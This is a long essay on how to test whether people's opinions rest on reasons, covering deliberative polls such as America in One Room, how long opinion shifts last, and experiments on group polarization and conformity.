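A fair test of the homework question would need arguments against both answers. People who favour finding out could read that the boy may never learn enough arithmetic. People who favour firm rules could read that a boy who works only under compulsion may stop when nobody is checking. The same person or chatbot should present both arguments. Dutilh Novaes (2023) argues in *Can arguments change minds?* that an argument's effect depends on its context as well as its quality. A teacher's case for rules, for example, might succeed simply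 because people trust teachers.

Researchers could match the arguments for strength by trying them on undecided people and adjusting them until each moves opinion equally far. This would let them compare how firmly the two groups hold their views. To find out which view deserves support, however, researchers should give each side the best case anyone can make. If the best case for curiosity really is better than the best case for rules, matching the arguments would require weakening it.

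Some participants should read a deliberately weak argument, such as "most parents set rules" or "rules are old-fashioned", and others should answer again without reading an argument. The invented figures below show why all three groups are necessary.

| Kind of participants | Keep their answer after no argument | After a weak argument | After a strong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 90% | 90% | 90% |
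| Easily swayed | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Responsive to reasons | 90% | 87% | 60% |

A researcher who used only the strong argument couldn't tell the last two rows apart. One who simply admired steadfastness would prefer the stubborn.

The researchers should also compare how often each answer survives, not just count supporters at the end, because opinion can be very lopsided at the start. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that only 27% of participants approved of the sacrifice in the footbridge dilemma before reading any counterarguments. Suppose 100 people split this way each read an argument against their own answer, and one in five on each side switches. About 5 people leave the minority and 15 join it, so its support rises from 27 to roughly 36. Counting supporters would make the minority's case look stronger, although both arguments persuaded the same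 share of their readers.

Participants should have at least a night to think, and should answer in private. In the last of the 2026 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post and say whether they would share it. Chatbots that argued for a theory often raised private belief substantially but had little effect on what people were willing to post, so a public answer may hide a change of mind.

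Finally, the researchers should ask again a month later, about a different child, without reminding people of what they said. Suppose Ruth read the argument about arithmetic and kept her answer. When she hears about the girl who won't practise the piano, she says that the parent should first find out why, since missing a few weeks of practice will do the girl no lasting harm. She is applying the same principle that led her to make an exception for a boy who was falling badly behind. That would be better evidence that she has a reason for her view than the fact that she kept her answer after reading the argument.

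## What do deliberative polls change, and does the change last?

In a deliberative poll, people hear good arguments on both sides, have time to think and answer privately at the end, which is much of what a fair test of an endorsement requires. These polls can change people's views on policy a great deal. In the best-known American case, however, most of the change had disappeared ten months later, although participants were still more interested in politics than a control group was.

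### The method

Most citizens have little reason to study public questions, because one opinion among millions will almost never decide anything. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to address this problem by gathering a few hundred people, so that each opinion counts for more and others will hear it. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure.

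1. Researchers draw a random sample of the public, balanced so that important groups appear in roughly the right proportions.
2. Participants answer a survey before they have seen any material.
3. They receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people who disagree about the topic checks it for accuracy and balance.
4. Researchers assign participants at random to small groups, which discuss the proposals with a moderator.
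5. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts, who also disagree with each other.
6. Participants answer the same survey again in confidence.
7. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys too.

Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach a joint verdict, unlike members of a citizens' jury, who usually do. This reduces the pressure to agree and lets researchers follow each person's answers.

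Fishkin and colleagues say that the final survey shows what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Like the philosophers' claims about what a better-informed Ruth would want, this is a claim about a hypothetical situation. It doesn't predict what the public will think next month, since most people will never attend such an event. The claim holds only if the participants resemble the public, the conditions for deliberation are good, and those conditions caused the change.

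Mailing everyone the briefing would be much cheaper than holding a deliberative poll, but Fishkin and colleagues say that when earlier polls separated the parts of the event, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Members of the Australian jury on the Bloomfield Track, however, changed most during the information phase.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for America in One Room, an event held over a long weekend, and 523 of them completed it. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The control group had 844 voters.

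Some of the shifts were very large. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), an account from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, gives these examples.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 66% | 34% |
| Use taxes to cut greenhouse gases | Republicans | 33% | 44% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 83% | 59% |
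| Join the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Democrats | 66% | 88% |

The parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. Some of this movement could be regression to the mean, because the researchers picked those 26 partly because many people gave extreme answers in the first survey. But the control group answered the same questions and hardly moved.

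Participants also came to dislike the other party less. Republicans with the strongest policy beliefs raised their average rating of Democrats from 5 to 29 out of 100, and their Democratic counterparts raised their average rating of Republicans from 8 to 24.

### Ten months later

The researchers repeated the policy questions in July 2020. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

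| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Over the weekend, participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on everything else. Ten months later, less than a third of the shift on immigration and about a sixth of the shift on foreign policy remained, but almost all of the small shift on health care did. The average understates how far individuals moved during the weekend, because conservatives tended to move left and liberals tended to move right.

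The weekend may not have caused even the shifts that remained. Participants' overall score was still significantly lower than at the start, but the effect seemed to disappear when the researchers compared it with the control group's change over the same ten months. CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, describes the remaining differences as significant compared with the control group, which contradicts the article. PolicyEd's account, that participants mostly returned to their old views, is closer to the article's findings.

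Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not harm the poll's main purpose. A government that wants advice needs to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and can expect them to forget some of those arguments later. This is a reasonable defence of the poll as a source of advice, but the final answers were still not stable over time, however much thought went into them.

### Votes and interest in politics

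The two groups differed much more in how they planned to vote. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. The gap was about 4 points in the control group, close to the actual result.

The weekend probably caused only part of this difference. According to the tables in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, participants were already 0.33 points more liberal than the control group before they went to Dallas, which is more than the 0.27 points the weekend moved them. They were also better educated, and slightly fewer of them were Republicans. Fishkin and colleagues point out that these differences stayed about the same from survey to survey, so dropouts did not create the gap in voting. But the initial differences could have contributed to it.

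The researchers tried to allow for this by predicting each participant's vote from the control group's answers, taking into account earlier opinions of both candidates. The predictions were about right for most participants. Those who unexpectedly voted for Biden mainly had policy scores between 3 and 5, and were particularly likely to be women or people without a degree. The researchers also estimated that participants' move to the left during the weekend raised the chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall and 6 points in this middle group. This estimate assumes that no unmeasured factor influenced both a person's shift in policy views and their vote.

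The evidence on engagement is more convincing. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions worth hearing and to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Their scores on the questions about Congress rose only in the months after they left Dallas, so they seem to have started paying more attention to political news.

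It is less clear that more of them voted. In the middle group, participants were 6.4 points more likely than control members to say they would vote, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Shorter and smaller follow-ups

Views lasted better after a later event about election rules, which more than 500 people joined online, on a platform that uses AI to help run the discussions. *America in One Room: Democratic Reform*, a follow-up study from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports their answers before the event, at its end and about three months later.

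| Answer | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions after prison (everyone) | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| The same proposal (Republicans) | 35% | 57% | 48% |
| Let citizens register to vote online (Republicans) | 30% | 48% | 38% |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at polling places and during the count (everyone) | 49% | 72% | 59% |
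| Let voters rank candidates in congressional primaries (everyone) | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots (everyone) | 57% | 64% | 64% |

In most of these rows, roughly half of the shift remained, and all the lasting changes were significant compared with the control group. However, the lab concentrated on proposals where the change had lasted, so the shift may have faded more on a typical proposal. We also can't conclude that people hold on to new views about elections longer than new views about immigration, because the follow-up on elections came after three months and the one on immigration after ten.

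In July 2024, the organisers held an event for young first-time voters. The Close Up Foundation (2024), which helped to run it, reports 430 participants. *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* (Siu) describes two later surveys, one before and one after that year's election. They found that some changes of opinion persisted, including more commitment to bipartisan energy policy, but the conference abstract does not report how large these changes were.

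*Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (Hall, Wilson and Newman, 2011) describes a much smaller study in Idaho that looked more closely at individuals. The researchers invited people to a one-day event in Boise about the state's energy. The 61 who came rated fossil fuels, renewables, nuclear power, hydropower and conservation from −5 to +5. They all heard a presentation and an expert panel, and about half also discussed the options in small groups. Eight to ten months later, 44 of them gave telephone interviews.

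The researchers counted a change as substantive if someone switched between support and opposition, or moved to or from neutral. By this standard, about 30% of participants changed their view of fossil fuels during the event, but only 5% changed their view of renewables. Nuclear power became less popular, but average support for the other options hardly moved because people had changed their minds in opposite directions.

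The new opinions were not very durable. Of the participants who rated fossil fuels again in the interview, 39% had changed their rating substantively since the end of the event. In the interview, 30% gave fossil fuels exactly the same rating as before the event, and only 19% gave the same rating as at the end of it. This suggests a drift back to old views, but the difference between the two groups is about three people. The analysis also excluded the control groups, so some of the switching may be ordinary variation.

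### Why did the views fade?

Participants may never have absorbed the views they reported on the last day. Someone who hears an impressive expert on Saturday might change a rating from 8 to 4 on Sunday and be unable to explain why a month later. One participant in Idaho told a friend about the event "when I could still remember what I had heard".

The Dallas voting results weakly support this explanation. Policy views predicted votes better among participants than in the control group, but this advantage was smallest for the views participants held at the end of the weekend, larger for the views they had arrived with, and largest for the views they held ten months later. If participants had really adopted the weekend's conclusions, those conclusions should have predicted their votes at least as well as their earlier or later views did. But the differences could easily be due to chance.

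Fishkin and colleagues put more weight on participants' return to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter campaign, when many would have heard mainly one side again. *Deliberative Distortions*, a study of small-group discussions, similarly proposes that deliberation can undo outside influences on people's attitudes.

But the group could equally have influenced participants, who each spent the weekend with the same dozen people. If some moved towards the group's views because they liked its members or wanted their approval, that influence would have worn off at home. So when people return to their old views, we can't tell from this alone whether their friends or the group had distorted their judgment.

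Later events could also have given people good reasons to reconsider their views. Participants mentioned home improvements, trips abroad and local disputes over power plants when Hall, Wilson and Newman asked about their opinions. Someone who changes their mind about solar power after installing panels has learned something a briefing could not have taught them.

Events explain the Dallas results less well. Participants had moved left on immigration and right on the economy, and by the following July they had drifted back to the right on immigration and back to the left on the economy. A general swing in opinion would have moved them the same way on both issues. Events may explain the health care result, though. The pandemic could have kept participants' new views in place while moving the control group in the same direction, so the views could have lasted even if the weekend had no lasting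 effect.

More frequent surveys would help separate these explanations. If people never absorbed their new views, most of the fading should happen within weeks, even among those who avoid politics. If their surroundings caused the fading, people with friends in both parties should keep their new views longer. If events caused it, opinions should change around the time of those events, including in the control group. Researchers could try this with groups such as the 400 first-time voters who, according to the Hoover Institution, deliberated in Washington in July 2026.

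### Agreeing on what the question is

A change of opinion can be an improvement or a mistake, so researchers have also looked for signs that participants reason better. The simplest sign is a gain in knowledge. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) compared scores on factual questions before and after deliberative polls on subjects such as electricity in Texas and the British monarchy. The average score rose by 22 points out of 100. Some of this may come from seeing the same questions twice, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

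List and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people came to see a question in the same way. This matters because majority voting can otherwise produce a cycle, in which every option loses to some other option. Suppose a town must build one power plant, and its voters divide into three equal groups.

- One group prefers coal to gas to wind.
- Another prefers gas to wind to coal.
- The last prefers wind to coal to gas.

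Two-thirds of the voters prefer coal to gas, two-thirds prefer gas to wind, and two-thirds prefer wind to coal, so whichever the town builds, a majority would prefer one of the other options.

This can't happen if everyone places the options along the same line and likes each one less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The line might run from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean, with coal at one end, gas in between and wind at the other. If voters are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

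Real groups rarely fit a line perfectly, so List and colleagues measured how close they come:

*S* = largest number of people whose preferences fit one line ÷ total number of people.

With three options, a ranking fits the line unless it puts the middle option last. If 15 of 100 people put gas last, and more than 15 put each of the other options last, *S* is 0.85.

The researchers calculated *S* for 13 issues from nine deliberative polls, and it rose by 0.10 on average. It rose by 0.14 on issues that had received little public attention. On three prominent issues, including whether Australia should become a republic, it didn't rise on average, perhaps because people had already heard plenty of debate.

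Participants did not generally come to want the same thing. Before one of the Texas polls, 69% of those with a first choice chose wind or solar power. Afterwards, 29% did, and 51% chose conservation. First choices had become more evenly spread, but *S* rose from 0.41 to 0.56, which means participants agreed more about what they were choosing between.

*S* rose more among participants who ended up knowing more (0.15) than among the rest (0.05). List and colleagues take this as evidence that people were learning, not just copying politicians they trusted. In New Haven, half the participants discussed an airport first and half discussed sharing tax revenue first. In each half, *S* on revenue sharing rose mainly around the time they discussed it, so the event itself probably caused the change.

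*S* would rise whether the briefing had clarified the question or narrowed it, so a rise doesn't show that the shared line was the right one. If the briefing presents energy as a choice between cost and cleanliness, the people who study it most carefully will be the most likely to see energy that way. They may overlook a third consideration, such as whether the power stays on in a storm.

### Do reasons and preferences match?

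Niemeyer and colleagues developed the Deliberative Reason Index to measure whether a group's disagreements about what to do match its disagreements about why. In the Bloomfield Track jury, for example, participants considered statements such as the claim that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs, and ranked five options, from closing the road to sealing it with bitumen.

1. Each person sorts 20 to 40 statements from "most agree" to "most disagree" and ranks the options.
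2. For every pair of people, the researchers calculate the correlation between how they sorted the statements, and then the correlation between how they ranked the options. Twelve jurors make 66 pairs.
3. They compare the two correlations. The closer the correlations are across all the pairs, the higher the group's score.

These invented pairs show how it works.

| Pair | Correlation on statements | Correlation on options | Gap |
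|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree about the road's effects and about what to do | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Agree about the effects but want opposite things | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Want the same thing for conflicting reasons | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The index doesn't reward agreement for its own sake. Two people who disagree about everything count as perfectly consistent, because each can see how the other's conclusion follows from a different view of the facts or of what matters.

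The score rose in the great majority of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. Group building, in which participants establish at the start how they will treat one another, made the most difference. In forums on complex issues that lacked group building, telling participants that their decision would directly affect policy may have made their reasoning worse.

Niemeyer and colleagues say that conformity should not produce a higher score. This is true if people copy only the group's conclusion, since their reasons will no longer match their preferences. But if they copy its reasons too, every correlation will move towards 1 and the gaps will close. A group that accepts the same false claim about coral reefs could also be perfectly consistent. The index is a useful check on whether people connect their preferences with their reasons, but it can't show that the reasons are good.

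### Who attends, what they read and whom they want to please

The people who come to a deliberative poll may not resemble the public. In Idaho, Hall, Wilson and Newman wrote to 2,000 randomly selected people, and 504 returned the first survey. Of these respondents, 79% were men, compared with 51% of the local population, and 39% were over 65, compared with 10%. The 61 people who attended were broadly similar to the respondents, and some complained that there were too many "white-haired old men". Twenty-one of the 61 had studied or worked in energy or a related field.

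Larger polls can recruit more representative participants. America in One Room recruited from a nationally representative panel, and before the event its participants were no more likely than the control group to think that their opponents had good reasons, though they were still more liberal and better educated. A good control group can show how deliberation changed the people who came, even if they were unusual, but not what the people who stayed at home would have thought if they had deliberated.

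The briefing may also favour one side. Opponents can check each other's facts, but an accurate briefing can still leave out the best argument for a position. Experts can also differ in charm. Hall and colleagues describe a study in which participants turned sharply against a waste incinerator, a shift its researchers attributed to the more persuasive speakers. In Dallas, participants moved right on the economy and left on immigration, so a consistent partisan bias is unlikely, but the two briefings could have been slanted in opposite directions. Organisers could test whether the choice of briefing matters by asking two committees to write separate briefings, giving each to half of the groups, and comparing the conclusions they reach.

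Participants may also want to please the organisers. Confidential questionnaires help, and balanced materials make it hard to guess which policy the organisers prefer. Participants can much more easily guess that the organisers would like people to become more moderate and think better of their opponents. People in Dallas filled in the final questionnaire just before they left, after a weekend of civil discussion, and some may have given answers that seemed to suit the occasion. Such answers would also have faded by the following July. A different polling firm could ask the same questions a week later, without mentioning the event, to see whether people had already gone back to their old views.

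## When does discussion make people more extreme?

Discussion is most likely to make people more extreme when they already lean the same way and talk without rules, a moderator or balanced information. In Dallas, Republicans and Democrats talked in mixed, moderated groups and moved closer together on many proposals. Psychologists who let people talk freely have often found that their views become more extreme. The two kinds of discussion differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter, though experiments in Finland have begun to separate their effects.

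### From the risky shift to group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. He asked people to advise characters in short stories, such as an engineer who could leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. Each person gave the lowest chance of success at which the character should take the risk, and then the group agreed on an answer. The groups usually accepted worse odds than their members had on average, a pattern psychologists called the risky shift.

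The name soon proved too narrow, because groups became more cautious on some stories, mainly where their members had been cautious to begin with. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in political attitudes, which needn't involve risk. Small groups of French students discussed President de Gaulle and American foreign aid. The students began by liking de Gaulle and distrusting the Americans, and discussion strengthened both attitudes. Sunstein (2009), in *Polarization*, suggests that this experiment helps explain events as different as the rise of fascism and the financial crisis of 2008, but small student discussions are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

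Group polarization occurs when a group's members move further, after discussion, in the direction they already leaned. In everyday use, "polarization" means a society splitting into hostile camps. Group polarization may instead make a group more united, and it contributes to a wider split only if other groups are moving the opposite way.

### Why people move outward

Conformity alone doesn't obviously explain group polarization. If everyone in a group moved to the group's average, they would agree more, but the average would stay where it was.

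One explanation is that people hear new arguments, most of which support their side. Suppose Ruth talks with two others who also think the parent should find out what draws the boy to the computer. Each of them knows two arguments for this and one against, and no two people know the same argument. After everyone has shared their arguments, Ruth knows six for and three against. The difference has grown from one to three, but the ratio is still two to one. She will become surer if she judges by the difference, but she has no reason to change if she judges by the ratio.

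Judging by the lead can be reasonable. If each argument is independent evidence that doubles the odds in favour of its side, Ruth should start at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and finish at 8 to 1, or about 89%. If three people who favour firm rules meet next door and pool their arguments in the same way, they will finish about 89% sure of the opposite view. If all six had met in one room, they would have had nine arguments on each side and no reason to prefer either. If Ruth makes a mistake, it is to treat the arguments she heard as a fair sample when everyone in the room already agreed with her.

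Social comparison could also make people more extreme, even if nobody offers a reason. Many people like to think they are a little more patient with children than average. If Ruth finds that the other two are just as patient as she is, she may argue for even more patience to stay ahead of them or to win their approval.

Psychologists tested these explanations separately. In some experiments, participants learned other people's positions but not their reasons, and in others they read arguments without learning the writers' positions. In a 1986 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of such experiments, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute to polarization and that arguments tend to have the larger effect.

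Luskin and colleagues also mention in *Deliberative Distortions* that people with weak opinions may do most of the conforming. Suppose four people rate a proposal at 55, 60, 80 and 85 out of 100, an average of 70. If the two moderates move to 70 and the others keep their ratings, the average rises to about 76. The group has polarized, although nobody has moved past its original average.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

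Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied 63 citizens of Colorado from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The researchers turned away people whose politics didn't fit their city's reputation, so that the discussion groups would be like-minded. Each group had about six people from the same city and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

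1. Each person recorded an opinion anonymously.
2. The group discussed the issue and tried to agree on an answer.
3. Each person recorded an opinion anonymously again.

The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. The gap between the cities widened, while members of the same group agreed more with one another. A liberal in Boulder who had doubts about affirmative action, for instance, was likely to have fewer after the discussion.

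The final answers were anonymous, so participants were probably not just trying to please the group, though some may have felt loyal to a position they had just helped to agree. The experiment had no control group, but regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the results, since it would tend to bring the answers in both cities back towards the middle. A bigger limitation is that the 63 participants formed only about ten groups. Members of a group heard the same conversation, so they are not independent cases, and one forceful speaker could have swayed them all.

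### Twenty-one deliberative polls

*Deliberative Distortions* looked for the same effect on a much larger scale. Luskin and colleagues combined 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Taking each group's answers on each issue separately gave 2,601 cases. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured polarization as

polarization = (average after − average before) × side,

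where *side* is +1 if the group's average began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.1, and so does one that moves from 0.4 to 0.3. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1.

The researchers also checked whether group members' views became more alike, and whether groups moved towards the initial views of their more advantaged members, meaning men and people with more education or income.

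| Change | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Members became more alike | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Average moved towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Average moved towards the views of advantaged members | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

All of these changes are small. A group of 20 would average about −0.022 if four or five members each moved a tenth of the scale towards the other side. But individual participants did change their opinions, moving by about a fifth of the scale on average.

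Luskin and colleagues reason that if people had mainly been seeking approval and avoiding disagreement, the groups would have polarized and become much more uniform. They conclude that participants were mostly weighing the arguments. This is plausible, but the test is fairly weak. They also say that weighing the arguments could move a group either way, depending on how the outside world had shaped its members' opinions, so some groups moving each way is poor evidence that participants weighed the arguments. An average can also hide a lot of movement within groups, and *Beyond Polarization* (2026) warns that standard measures of polarization may miss it.

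The results also don't contradict the Colorado experiment. Deliberative polls mix people at random, so most groups contain people on both sides. A group that starts at 0.52 has almost no shared leaning for discussion to strengthen.

### Like-minded groups with rules

Researchers have to test procedures on people who already agree to find out whether good procedures can prevent polarization. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, ran such a test in Finland, on the topic of immigration. They surveyed residents of the Turku region and used their answers to 14 questions to give each person a score from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour). They left out people near the middle and invited some of the rest to a one-day event, which 207 attended.

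The researchers randomly assigned participants either to a like-minded group, entirely for or entirely against immigration, or to a mixed group of eight with four from each side. Everyone saw a factual briefing and then talked in their groups for about four hours, including lunch. A moderator read out rules about respecting other opinions and giving reasons. The researchers did not tell participants whether their group was like-minded.

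| Participants | Before | After | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against immigration, like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | 6.15 |
| Against immigration, mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | 6.32 |
| For immigration, like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | 10.60 |
| For immigration, mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | 10.04 |

Opponents of immigration became more favourable to it even when they talked only to other opponents. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that rules and moderation restrain polarization.

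The control group makes me doubt this conclusion. Opponents of immigration who only answered the surveys also became more favourable, by 0.50 points, and supporters became less favourable, by 0.51. The researchers suggest that the surveys made people think about immigration. Regression to the mean could have had the same effect, because the researchers chose people whose views were away from the middle. Either way, subtracting the control group's change gives a different result.

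| Participants | Change during the event | Change in control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against, like-minded groups | +0.67 | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| Against, mixed groups | +1.80 | +0.50 | +1.30 |
| For, like-minded groups | +0.29 | −0.51 | +0.80 |
| For, mixed groups | −0.06 | −0.51 | +0.45 |

By this measure, discussion made everyone more favourable to immigration than they would otherwise have been. Supporters in like-minded groups became 0.8 points more favourable, and opponents moved much less when they talked only to other opponents than they did in mixed groups. The mix of opinions seems to have had roughly the effect that theories of polarization predict, on top of a general shift towards tolerance.

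The subtraction is only approximate. Opponents in like-minded groups happened to start closer to the middle than those in the control group, so they had less room to drift back toward it. There were also only five such groups.

The general shift has several possible causes. Some arguments against immigration may lose influence because they are hard to make aloud to strangers under rules requiring respect. Participants may also have given the answers they thought respectable, but the surveys were anonymous, and the views of opponents in like-minded groups kept shifting in the same direction for three weeks after they went home.

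### What happens without the rules

All the groups in the immigration experiment had rules, a moderator and a briefing, so the experiment can't show what any of them contributed. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues tested the rules and moderator directly in a study published in Swedish, *Samtal om svenskan* (2018). They divided 187 Finnish-speaking Finns by whether they were favourable to or critical of the position of the Swedish language in Finland. The subject was topical because of a citizens' initiative to end compulsory Swedish in schools.

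Everyone received the same neutral fact sheet and talked for two hours with people on their own side, either in person or by video. In half the groups, a moderator enforced rules about listening, giving reasons and staying open to other views. The other half had no rules, and the moderator was present but did not guide the discussion.

In groups without rules, opinions became more extreme by an average of 0.31 points on a 14-point scale. In groups with rules, they became more moderate by 0.16 points. Supporters of Swedish moved 0.37 points further in favour without rules and hardly moved with them. Critics moved 0.25 points further against Swedish without rules, but 0.32 points towards it with them. Because groups were randomly assigned to have rules or not, regression to the mean should have affected both kinds equally.

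This is the most direct evidence that procedure matters, but the difference is less than half a point out of 14. Lindell and colleagues also treated participants as independent of each other in their statistical tests, which makes the result look more certain than it is. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same result but appears to describe the same experiment rather than a replication.

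### Eighty studies

Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed 80 published studies in *Deliberation and polarization* (2023). Discussion increased polarization in 29 and reduced it in 31. Most of the others found no effect or an effect that depended on other factors. The results varied greatly with the kind of discussion.

| Kind of study | Number | More polarization | Less polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
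| Like-minded groups only | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Diverse groups only | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| Face to face | 51 | 31% | 41% |
| Online | 14 | 43% | 36% |

These comparisons can't show what caused the differences, because the features tend to occur together. Political scientists usually recruit diverse groups and give them facilitators and information, whereas social psychologists often have small groups talk briefly without any of these. About 59% of the political science studies found that discussion reduced polarization, compared with 16% of those in social psychology. Researchers in each field may also be more likely to publish the results they expect. And a facilitator who hopes for moderation may unintentionally reveal this to participants.

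The studies also defined polarization differently. Some counted a group as polarized if its members moved together towards one extreme, and others only if it split into opposing camps. A group that starts with a slight lean and ends in enthusiastic agreement has polarized by the first definition and depolarized by the second. So the even split between 29 and 31 doesn't show that discussion is equally likely to have either effect.

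### Which features have researchers tested?

*Deliberative Distortions* credits three features of deliberative polls with preventing polarization. Participants don't have to reach a joint decision, moderators discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer, and the groups are random samples. The Colorado experiment had none of these features, and it had no briefing or moderators.

| Feature | Colorado groups | Deliberative polls | Finnish experiments |
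|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of opinions | Like-minded | Random mix | Grönlund and colleagues varied it |
| Rules and a moderator | Neither | Both | Lindell and colleagues varied them together |
| Balanced information | None | Briefing and experts | Everyone received it |
| Joint decision | Groups tried to reach one | None | Neither team varied it |
| Announcing a position | Hard to avoid | Discouraged | Neither team varied it |

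The untested features could matter. A group that has to agree gives its members a reason to join whichever side is ahead, and someone who has announced a position may feel bound to defend it. Researchers could test both by giving like-minded groups the same briefing, asking half the groups for a verdict, and banning shows of hands in half of the groups that must reach a verdict and half of those that need not. They also need to separate the effect of the rules from that of the moderator. If written rules work without a moderator, any club or online forum could adopt them cheaply.

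### Groups and moral dilemmas

Most of these experiments concern policy, but discussion can also shift judgments about right and wrong. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, presented groups of four or five people with dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a greater number. Participants judged the act privately, then together, then privately again. The joint judgments were more utilitarian, meaning more accepting of the act, than the private ones.

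Group polarization doesn't fully explain why discussion can make people more willing to approve of breaking a moral rule. If most members of a group think it wrong to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, polarization should make them more opposed. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that sharing the decision makes approval less stressful. In their second experiment, held online, people were less anxious during and after the discussion.

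It is unclear whether the calmer judgment is the better one. Rawls excluded judgments that people make when they are frightened or upset, which favours the group's judgment. But discomfort at the thought of killing someone may be a useful warning, and people may feel it less when they share responsibility with four others.

When participants answered alone again, their judgments were less utilitarian than those they had just made as a group. A researcher who recorded only the group's verdict would therefore have attributed to some members a view they did not hold in private. In Colorado, by contrast, people kept their more extreme opinions when they answered anonymously.

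### Why a polarized judgment feels settled

In a book summarised by Lindell and colleagues, Sunstein argues that discussion makes like-minded people more extreme by making them more convinced. Ruth leaves her group with six arguments for her view and the support of two people who seemed sensible. She has also heard three objections, but only from people who had already rejected them. If someone raises one later, she can reasonably feel that she has considered it.

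Her answers may also become more stable simply because she has moved away from the middle. Suppose her leaning is 60 on a scale from 0 (firm rules) to 100 (find out what draws the boy), and her answer on any given day is equally likely to fall anywhere from 40 to 80. A quarter of the time it will be below 50, on the side of firm rules. If a researcher asks her on two days, there is about a 38% chance that she will change sides. Now suppose the discussion moves her leaning to 75. With the same spread, her answers range from 55 to 95, and she never changes sides.

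The father who favours firm rules could spend the same hour next door and move from 40 to 25. He too would then pass every delay test, so discussion would have made both of their views stable while moving them in opposite directions.

Stability is then much weaker evidence of wisdom. If a discussion among like-minded people raises the survival rates of both wise and unwise endorsements to 95%, passing the test no longer helps tell them apart.

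But becoming more extreme is not always a mistake. Abolitionists who met among themselves probably became fiercer opponents of slavery, and they were right. Some scholars value discussion among like-minded people because it helps disadvantaged people work out their case before they face opponents. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) rejects the assumption that polarization is suspect and moderation desirable. It found that people who became more extreme in the Finnish immigration experiment did not differ from those who became more moderate in social background, thinking or emotions.

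Researchers could learn more by bringing Ruth's group and the father's group together after both have polarized. The groups would exchange all 18 arguments and then answer in private. If the arguments are equally good, both groups should lose most of the confidence they gained. If one group's arguments are much better, the other group should shift more. If neither group shifts, their confidence probably rests on something other than the arguments.

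## Do groups agree because of reasons or because of conformity?

Groups agree because of both reasons and conformity, and their final answers rarely show which mattered more. People often repeat a unanimous group's moral judgment even when nobody has explained it, though some return to their own view in private. Moderated discussions among strangers probably put people under less pressure, but persuasion is still hard to separate from conformity there.

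In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence. Under normative influence, people go along with others to be accepted or to avoid standing out. Under informational influence, they treat what others say as evidence of what is right. That evidence may be a reason others give or just the fact that others hold the view.

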